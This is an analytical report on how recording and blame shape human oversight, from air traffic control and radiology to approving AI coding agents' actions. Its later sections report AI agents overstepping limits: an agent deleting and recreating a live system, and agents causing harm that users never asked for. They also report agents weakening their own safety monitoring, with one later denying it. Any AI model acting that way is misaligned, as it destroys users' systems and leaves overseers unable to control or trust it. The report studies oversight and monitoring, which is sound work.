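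Reported errors rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA said this was mostly because of better reporting. NATCA (2011) largely agreed in testimony to Congress, though it also mentioned the strain of having many trainees.

The inspector general was less convinced, because errors had also risen at the centres with automatic detection, where controllers' honesty should matter less. The inspector general also found that 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that the FAA had previously allowed under a waiver. The table separates these effects, and its last two rows are calculated from the inspector general's totals.

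| Facilities | Errors in 2009 | Errors in 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with long-standing automatic detection | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All others | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| All others, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

Without those landings, recorded errors rose by about the same percentage at both kinds of facility. If protection had made controllers much more honest, the increase should have been clearly larger at facilities that depended on self-reports, so the 53% increase is weak evidence that protection improves reporting. Controllers didn't necessarily get worse at their jobs, because better replay tools and stricter attention to how pilots repeat instructions could have raised the count at both kinds of facility.

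The content of the reports is more encouraging. About half of the events that controllers described in the confidential programme were missing from the FAA's ordinary database, so facility managers didn't know about them. Controllers were evidently disclosing events they could have kept to themselves. Because these events were missing from the database, many may never have entered the official count, which is another reason to doubt that the programme drove the increase.

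### Just culture and where to draw the line

Aviation organisations' usual compromise between punishment and amnesty is a "just culture", in which they punish staff for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing but not for honest mistakes. In the foreword to GAIN's guide, the psychologist James Reason argues that the earlier idea of a "no-blame" culture ignored people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things. He estimates that organisations judge only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events as culpable. His estimate comes from the general experience of a few aviation organisations, not from a controlled study.

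The European Union wrote just culture into law with Regulation 376/2014, which defines it as a culture in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts aren't tolerated. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and governments should not prosecute inadvertent breaches they know about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management* cautions that people throughout an organisation also need the motivation and ability to apply the principle.

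A controller who forgets an aircraft during a busy hour has clearly made an honest mistake, and one who works drunk clearly hasn't. The cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a controller skips a required check because everyone on the shift does. New Zealand's regulator told GAIN that it tried to punish only recklessness, but that the country's law also made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this was why many people in aviation hesitated to report.

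A company's own rules can be just as uncertain. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline staff for most errors, but made an exception for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one" and left the judgement to managers. An employee who has reported one mistake therefore can't be sure what will happen if they report a second. The engineer who approved an AI agent's script in four seconds would face similar uncertainty, because a manager could see the approval as either reckless or an honest mistake.

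### Does protection shelter careless people?

Protection can make it harder to correct someone who keeps making the same mistake. David Conley, president of the FAA Managers Association, testified that the American programme was hindering managers who needed to correct controllers' errors, according to AP's *FAA manager criticizes new safety program*. The inspector general's finding gives his claim some support, since a manager can't retrain a controller over an event they never hear about.

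Denmark lets investigators give management a reporter's name in a few situations, including when the reporter no longer seems competent. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) says the employer may then retrain the person, limit their duties or withdraw their certification, as long as it doesn't do so as a punishment. This protects the public, but a controller who loses their job may not care much whether the employer meant it as punishment. American controllers and managers had a similar dispute over extra training, which Rosenkrans (2012) says strained their working relationships.

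Controllers who don't fear punishment might also be less careful. Nysei Moses, a front-line manager in Norfolk, Virginia, told AeroSafety World (2012) that managers there had worried about this but had seen the opposite. The FAA explains this by saying that people learn from describing what happened and what should have happened. But in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who explained themselves after committing to a position mostly defended it, which is a reason to doubt the FAA's explanation. People may be less defensive if what they say can't be used against them, but one manager's impression is not much evidence either way.

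A just culture is also unlikely to reveal much recklessness. People who know they were reckless have little reason to report it, because they know the protection doesn't cover them. Organisations need another way to find these cases, such as automatic detection or reports from colleagues. Protected reports are better at revealing confusing signs, bad procedures and ordinary slips.

### When courts obtain protected recordings

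Even strong protections usually have exceptions for courts. In 1995 an Ansett New Zealand aircraft crashed near Palmerston North, killing four people. The pilots' union objected to police obtaining the cockpit voice recording, but police won access in court. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001.

There is a reasonable case for letting police have such recordings. Families of the dead want to know whether a crime took place, and the recording may be the best evidence of it. It could also clear a wrongly suspected pilot. If pilots had complete immunity, the law would treat them more leniently than drivers or surgeons who kill someone through gross negligence.

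The argument against disclosure is that a single case can make thousands of other people less open. Reports in Denmark halved in the late 1990s after the regulator had to disclose their contents, which supports this argument. However, Sweden's experience suggests that a long-established system can survive a similar change. Under the international rules on accident investigation, authorities are therefore expected to weigh the benefit of releasing a recording against the harm to future investigations, but a pilot can't know in advance what a judge will decide.

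Even if a company promises not to discipline the people who oversee its AI agents for what the log shows, a court could still order the company to hand over the log.

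## What happens when the recorded person is overseeing a machine?

In brief experiments, people who have to answer for their accuracy usually check a machine's advice more carefully, but professional pilots tested the same way did not. A stored record may also make overseers less willing to contradict the machine, because they look worse afterwards if the machine was right. These experiments are more direct evidence about overseers than the evidence from policing, trucking or surgery, but most are small, and very few varied what people thought would be recorded.

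### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, such as when an engineer overseeing an AI agent doesn't notice that it skipped a backup. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it, such as when the engineer approves a harmful script because the agent labelled it safe.

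*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

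Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors, since students thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

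Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled well and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the aid would stop improving their overall results once it failed on about one event in five. A company that looked only at average results would be happy with this aid, even though the students let through just over half of its failures.

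### When accountability made people check

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Making them answer for other aspects of their work didn't have this effect. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort goes to whatever the employer measures. A company that holds engineers accountable for answering an agent's requests quickly shouldn't expect them to check the requests more carefully.

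Accountability for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, which was found earlier to make judgements noisier without improving them. The result may differ here because people in the flight task knew they could be more accurate by looking at the gauges. An engineer judging a script may have nothing as reliable to check.

In simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed, making some professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable.

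The link between feeling accountable and checking more is weaker evidence than an experimental effect would be, because conscientious pilots may do both. The researchers also found this link only after the planned comparison had shown no effect. One possible reason for the null result is that pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable. If so, recording may have little effect on experienced overseers who already take the job seriously, and more on people who have just been given the job along with new software.

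The pilots also tended to "remember" signals that they had expected but that hadn't been there. An overseer who explains an approval after an incident could therefore give a false account while believing it. This is another reason to distrust late explanations, besides the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues found.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable, so accountability seems to have helped students with the less reliable aid. However, each of the four groups had only about 13 students, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

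Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check a system's output carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Those told about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than those given only general information, but those told about their own responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Stating in a policy that "the reviewer is responsible for the final decision" may therefore change behaviour less than listing the agent's recent mistakes.

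### An experiment with and without data collection

One experiment comes fairly close to comparing recorded with unrecorded work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people manage resources in a computer game with an AI agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. No experimenter acted as an authority figure during the game.

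People who expected the interview shared more resources with the agent, as the published version also reports (León, Chiou and Wilkins, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*). The person's score and the agent's score both differed between the groups, but their combined score didn't differ significantly. People may have shared more because sharing seemed easier to defend in an interview than keeping everything.

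The experiment can't separate the effect of data collection from the effect of the interview. Only three of its 11 measures showed a significant difference, and how prepared people felt to justify their decisions wasn't one of them. Wilkins had found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, which helps explain why the evidence is still thin.

### When more pressure means more reliance on the machine

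Pressure to be right can make people rely less on AI without fully restoring their willingness to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to judge, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. With AI available and no reward for accuracy, people almost stopped declining, and they were correct about a third as often as people without AI. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for the AI's advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately. But they still declined far less often than people without AI.

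For an overseer, declining to judge usually means asking a colleague or sending the request back. The result suggests that financial incentives may make overseers check more but still leave them too reluctant to admit they don't understand a request. Blame may work differently from payment, because a person who fears blame may be more willing to pass a decision on, as in DeKay and Asch's model of defensive testing.

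Higher stakes can also have the opposite effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to give up their own correct answers more often when the AI was wrong. This was only a trend, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with payment. Still, longer review times in a company's logs don't necessarily mean that overseers have become more independent.

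A possible reason is that people under scrutiny want a decision that looks objective. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023), people estimated the value of a house, saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some used their final estimate to decide whether to sell the house, while others reported it on a loan application that an outsider would look at.

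When people didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, they relied on it more for the loan application than for the private decision. In a supplementary experiment, telling people to be objective rather than accurate also strengthened their preference for the algorithm. This looks like defensive behaviour, since following an algorithm is easy to justify to a bank. When people learned that the adviser was highly but not perfectly accurate, they relied more on both the human and the algorithm for private decisions, but for the loan application their reliance on the algorithm increased less. People who expect scrutiny may pay more attention to an algorithm's flaws once they know about them, which is consistent with Kupfer and colleagues' result.

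### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

An overseer who wants to avoid blame needs to guess how others will judge a disagreement with the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same and varied what the AI had found.

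| What the AI found | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |

These figures give the radiologist a reason to agree with the AI. A missed diagnosis is harder to defend if the AI raised an alarm and the radiologist dismissed it, and may be slightly easier to defend if the AI also gave the all-clear. Following a false alarm carries little risk of blame, because a patient who has an unnecessary second scan is unlikely to sue.

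The threshold model gives a rough estimate of this pressure. Suppose losing a lawsuit counts as a loss of 100 for the radiologist, a needless scan counts as a loss of 5, and every missed bleed leads to a trial. Without AI, the expected blame for a miss is 56, and the radiologist should order a scan when the chance of a bleed is above 5/61, or 8.2%. With a stored alarm, the expected blame rises to about 75 and the threshold falls modestly, to 5/80, or 6.3%. The real effect could be larger, because a stored alarm also makes it easier for lawyers to find cases worth bringing.

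Studies of treatment decisions show a similar pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a cancer patient whose doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about a chemotherapy dose. The advised dose was either the standard one or five times as high, and in every version the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

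| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, but its other statistics imply about 6.1.)

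A doctor who rejects the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the low ratings in that row don't isolate the effect of the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. The penalty for going against the AI was also 1.22 points for the unusual dose. In 2023, it was only 0.42 points for either dose. Germans also rated the doctor lower for going against the AI, although the difference was tiny among adults judging the unusual dose.

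The smaller penalty in 2023 could mean that people had become less impressed by AI, or that the samples differed. In either case, neither accepting nor rejecting an unusual recommendation gives the doctor much protection. All these experiments are simpler than a trial, in which jurors would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other.

The order of work also seems to affect how jurors judge liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which the radiologist either looked at a scan only after the AI had flagged it or also interpreted it independently. Jurors held the radiologist less liable when the scan was also interpreted independently, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this protection also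 applies when the AI misses the abnormality.

Some clinicians already worry about these judgements. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while two thought such tools could help them justify their decisions. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected to be blamed for trusting the machine, saying that if a patient died, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Fear of blame could therefore lead clinicians either to follow a tool or to override it.

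*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. It also points out that a clinician may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

### Do radiologists agree more when the AI's opinion stays on file?

Studies of mock jurors can show what radiologists have reason to fear, but not how they respond. The best behavioural evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a stored AI opinion changes how radiologists read chest X-rays. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently keep AI findings with the images, so the question is realistic.

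Five radiologists each read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results that they believed came from AI systems, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. Before one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be deleted after each reading. Before the other two, they said it would stay in the patient's file, and in one of these a box also marked the suspicious area.

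| What radiologists believed | Needless follow-ups when the AI raised a false alarm | Missed cancers when the AI gave a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Radiologists followed the AI's false alarms more often, by 5.5 percentage points, when they thought the result would be kept. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers wasn't. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that radiologists are less likely to disagree with the AI if the disagreement is recorded, and presume that agreeing feels legally safer.

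The threshold model predicts this pattern, but the evidence is very thin. With five radiologists and eight false alarms, each session had only 40 readings, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and couldn't be sued. Real legal stakes might make the effect larger.

It is also unclear which stored record affected the radiologists. In the sessions with stored results, Bernstein and colleagues told them, "we are going to keep your responses as well as the AI feedback". The radiologists may have reacted to the storage of their own answers, or to the experimenter's repeated mentions of the patient's file. When the AI was correct, storing the results made no difference to accuracy.

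Wrong AI advice had a much larger effect than storage. Missed cancers rose from 3% without AI to more than 20% with wrong advice. This comparison may overstate the effect, because the researchers picked the 12 images partly from those that radiologists had read well without AI. Some of those readings may have been lucky, in which case the radiologists would have done worse the next time even without AI. But this is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

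Pressure to agree with the machine isn't always harmful. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. If overseers already ignore good advice, fear of contradicting the machine could correct that mistake. But the same fear would also push them to accept bad advice, and an overseer who agrees out of fear no longer provides an independent check.

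### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. A camera facing the driver recorded Vasquez repeatedly looking down, and police found that a phone in the car had been streaming a television show. Vasquez's lawyers said their client had only been listening to the show. The video could not show everything Vasquez was looking at.

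The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also found serious problems at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

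Uber's managers could have used the camera to check whether safety drivers were paying attention, but they rarely looked at the recordings. The camera therefore mattered much more for assigning blame after the crash than for preventing it. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

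Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that such outcomes are common when people share control with automation. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open. A light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Operators took much of the blame for misunderstanding what was happening.

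Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with, and they made fatal mistakes. Elish argues that automation can take away people's practice and understanding while leaving them formally in charge.

The argument that blame can shift from the machine to the human is persuasive, but a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. The juror experiment supports it only partly. Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the bleed, but slightly less when the AI had missed it too, so they didn't automatically blame the human for the machine's mistake. Tempe is also a mixed case. A safety driver watching the road would probably have had time to react, and it is reasonable to expect people to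 do the job they accepted. But prosecuting the driver didn't correct the software or put a second person back in the car.

### How much carries over from police officers, truckers and clinicians?

An overseer's work differs from the work in earlier sections in ways that affect what recording can do, most obviously in its pace. A surgical team on Long Island had three safety checks per operation, while the loan reviewer described at the beginning had three hundred proposals a day. Results from surgery may therefore carry over to a few consequential approvals, but not to hundreds of routine ones.

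Failures are also much rarer in most real work than in the experiments. Skitka's students met 12 failures in about 67 minutes of flying, while an overseer may wait days for one and probably becomes less watchful. Rarity also makes accountability for accuracy less useful, even though it worked in the laboratory. Suppose two overseers each handle 44,000 requests a year, of which 44 are harmful, and neither ever blocks a harmless one. If the first stops 33 of the harmful requests and the second stops only 11, the first is right 99.975% of the time and the second 99.925%. A manager would hardly notice the difference, and could easily blame the better overseer if one of the 11 harmful requests they missed caused an outage.

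An overseer's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a police officer's. Someone injured by an officer can usually complain, but if an overseer approves a change that slowly corrupts a database, the mistake may stay hidden for months. Blame will then fall mostly on mistakes that cause sudden, obvious damage. Like the truck drivers who stopped exceeding their hours but drove faster, overseers may become careful about deletions and outages and pay less attention to slower, less obvious harm.

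Overseers have less control over the outcome than police officers or drivers do, and this may be the main limit on applying findings about those groups to overseers. An officer decides whether to hit someone, and a driver decides how fast to go, so fear of blame can change the harmful act directly. An overseer can only intervene in what a machine is already doing or proposing, often with poor information. Evidence that cameras restrained police officers in Santa Catarina is therefore a poor guide to whether a log would help an engineer stop more harmful scripts.

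Findings about how people avoid or falsify the record probably carry over better, because they depend less on the task. Doctors who dismiss software warnings are the closest comparison, since they also responded to a machine's output many times a day. But an engineer who clicks "approve" without paying attention gives the machine more of the decision than a doctor who dismisses a warning the same way, because the engineer is accepting the agent's plan and the doctor is continuing with their own.

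## What is recorded today about people who oversee AI agents?

Logs of people who oversee AI agents usually show what they approved and when, but rarely what was on their screen or how much else they had to do. Many approvals no longer leave an individual record, because users let the agent act without asking them or let a second AI system approve its actions. The law doesn't yet require much more. The European Union has postponed its logging rules for high-risk AI until at least December 2027, but California already has a rule about police reports that AI helped to write.

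### From approving every action to checking now and then

The best figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This was the default until August 2026. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users who find the prompts tiresome can write rules that allow certain commands, or switch the prompts off and interrupt when something looks wrong. Others check only the finished work, usually as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can read before it enters the main code. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro leave research agents running overnight and review the agents' pull requests in the morning. Companies can also examine a sample of sessions afterwards, often by having another model read them.

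The table combines figures from two Anthropic publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user interrupts.

| What Claude Code users did | How often | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | August |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans | August |
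| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | August |
| Approved everything automatically, newer users | About 20% of sessions | February |
| Approved everything automatically, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions | February |
| Interrupted the agent, newer users | 5% of turns | February |
| Interrupted the agent, experienced users | About 9% of turns | February |

Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions supports this, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many harms were prevented. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A person who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves no record.

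The experience of police in Rocinha suggested that overseers might give an agent standing permission to avoid having individual approvals logged. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had given such permission by writing a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules would let almost any code run. But nothing in these figures suggests that users feared blame. They seem to want fewer interruptions, like the engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* who said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time."

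### Does a 97% approval rate mean that nobody is reading?

Anthropic may be right to suspect that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the 97% approval rate it points to is poor evidence on its own, because most of the prompts are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second agent to review what its coding agent, Codex, wants to do outside a restricted area of the computer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of them, or 99%. The same reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by deleting something irreversibly. So a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still catch most dangerous requests. A manager who disciplined engineers for high approval rates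 would punish some who had read every prompt.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Their attention also faded during the session, with the share blocked falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

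The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this wasn't enough to make most of them read each command. The experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because there was no comparison group that didn't expect to be evaluated. Testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, and an engineer with a live database at stake might be more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and it didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the study, which is half of what matters under the threshold model.

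Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### When another AI system does the approving

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, starting with Claude Code, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its apps. In auto mode, a check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and the agent then usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person has to approve actions by hand again.

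This greatly shortens the record of what the overseer did. Under manual approval, OpenAI's 10,000 actions would have required 720 human decisions. With the reviewing agent, only three requests reached a human. People may well read three requests more carefully than 720, just as doctors gave more useful reasons when the software rarely asked for them. But the requests that remain are the difficult ones. An engineer who wrongly approves one of 720 requests has an error rate of 0.14%. If that request is among the three that still reach them, their error rate rises to 33%, although their judgement hasn't changed.

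Responsibility for the other actions becomes less clear. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constant prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. If a missed command deletes a customer's data, the log won't contain a human approval. An investigator may find only that the user was in auto mode, which the user may never have chosen because it was the default. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so a company could fault a user for ignoring that advice.

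### What the logs contain and what they leave out

OpenAI's Codex logs include users' prompts, their decisions to approve tools and the agent's network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. The prompts show what the person wanted the agent to do, which a record of only the time and the click would not. The logs don't show whether the person opened the file that a command would change, or understood it.

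An investigator can get some evidence of workload from a time-stamped log by counting how many requests came in the same hour. But the engineer who disliked clicking "approve" usually has three or four sessions open at once, and someone who reads only the session that went wrong will see only one of the agents the engineer was watching.

If an engineer refuses to run a script, the log can show the refusal but not what the script would have done, so it is hard to prove that refusing was right. If the engineer approves a harmful script, it runs and leaves evidence. Over time, the record may therefore accumulate proof of an overseer's mistakes and almost no proof of the harm the overseer prevented, even if nobody designed it that way.

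Records of finished work can also fail to show whether a person checked it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that developers or their tools merged 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests into the main code, compared with 43.3% for Google's Jules. It warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate means agents are merging their own work, not that a person approved it. Its definition of a review also excludes reviews by the author of the change. If an engineer's agent proposes a change under the engineer's name, and the engineer reads every line before merging it, the change still counts as unreviewed.

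Sometimes no single company has the whole record. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public interface involved a human in some way, but it can't see whether a customer's staff check the result later. The customer can, but may not have kept evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. It argues that they need to name a reviewer and record that person's authority, the events that should make the reviewer intervene, and what happened when they did.

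### The dispute over the Amazon outage

In February 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about who was to blame for the December outage involving the Kiro coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

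If Amazon is right, the decisive human mistake was in the permissions and not in a hasty approval, so a log of approvals might not contain it. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase "user error" whether the engineer set up those permissions or inherited them. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. Readers therefore have to choose between the account of a company with a reputation to protect and those of anonymous employees.

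Asking the agent what happened won't necessarily settle such a dispute. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them later denied it. An overseer who approves a request because of the agent's summary may be relying on false information. If the log then keeps the summary but not the underlying commands, it could also mislead an investigator.

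### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but they don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a later law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The stated reason was delays in setting technical standards and appointing national authorities. An agent that maintains an online shop's database would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

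The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the article doesn't require any information about the overseer. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a police database. There the log must contain at least:

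- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- who verified the result

These names matter because, under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The log's minimum contents would show who they were, but not what they looked at, how long they took or whether the second person already knew the first one's answer. A log could therefore look complete even if the second check was a formality. National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. It isn't clear whether the log must then name anyone, because the logging duty refers back to the same rule.

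Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand them, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. These duties fall on companies rather than overseers. The loan reviewer with three hundred proposals a day could argue that the employer had not provided the necessary support, and the log would help to prove it.

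The three articles don't restrict how an employer may use the logs against an overseer, although data-protection and employment law may. The purposes stated in Article 12 seem learning-oriented, but the logging could still be blame-oriented in practice.

### State rules for police

American states have started to regulate how police use AI. The research organisation CNA (2026) compared four of them. Texas emphasises public disclosure and the right of affected people to human review, Colorado requires annual impact assessments and bans some uses, and Utah concentrates on what agencies must check before they buy a system. California has the most detailed rules about records, and they apply to police reports.

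A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report is a fairly pure example of an overseer, because the AI drafts the text and the officer has to correct or approve it. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, turns body-camera audio into a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text and signs a statement that they have reviewed it.

In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that Draft One didn't keep the AI's original draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. The audit trail showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which sentences the officer had written. Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped write. Palm Beach County's sheriff could find more than 3,000 such reports, but only because each contained a searchable disclosure.

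Readers can't tell from the final report whether AI helped write it, either. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, who averaged 22 years' experience of approving reports, did no better than chance at identifying which of 80 reports were AI-assisted.

### How fear of disclosure shaped the record

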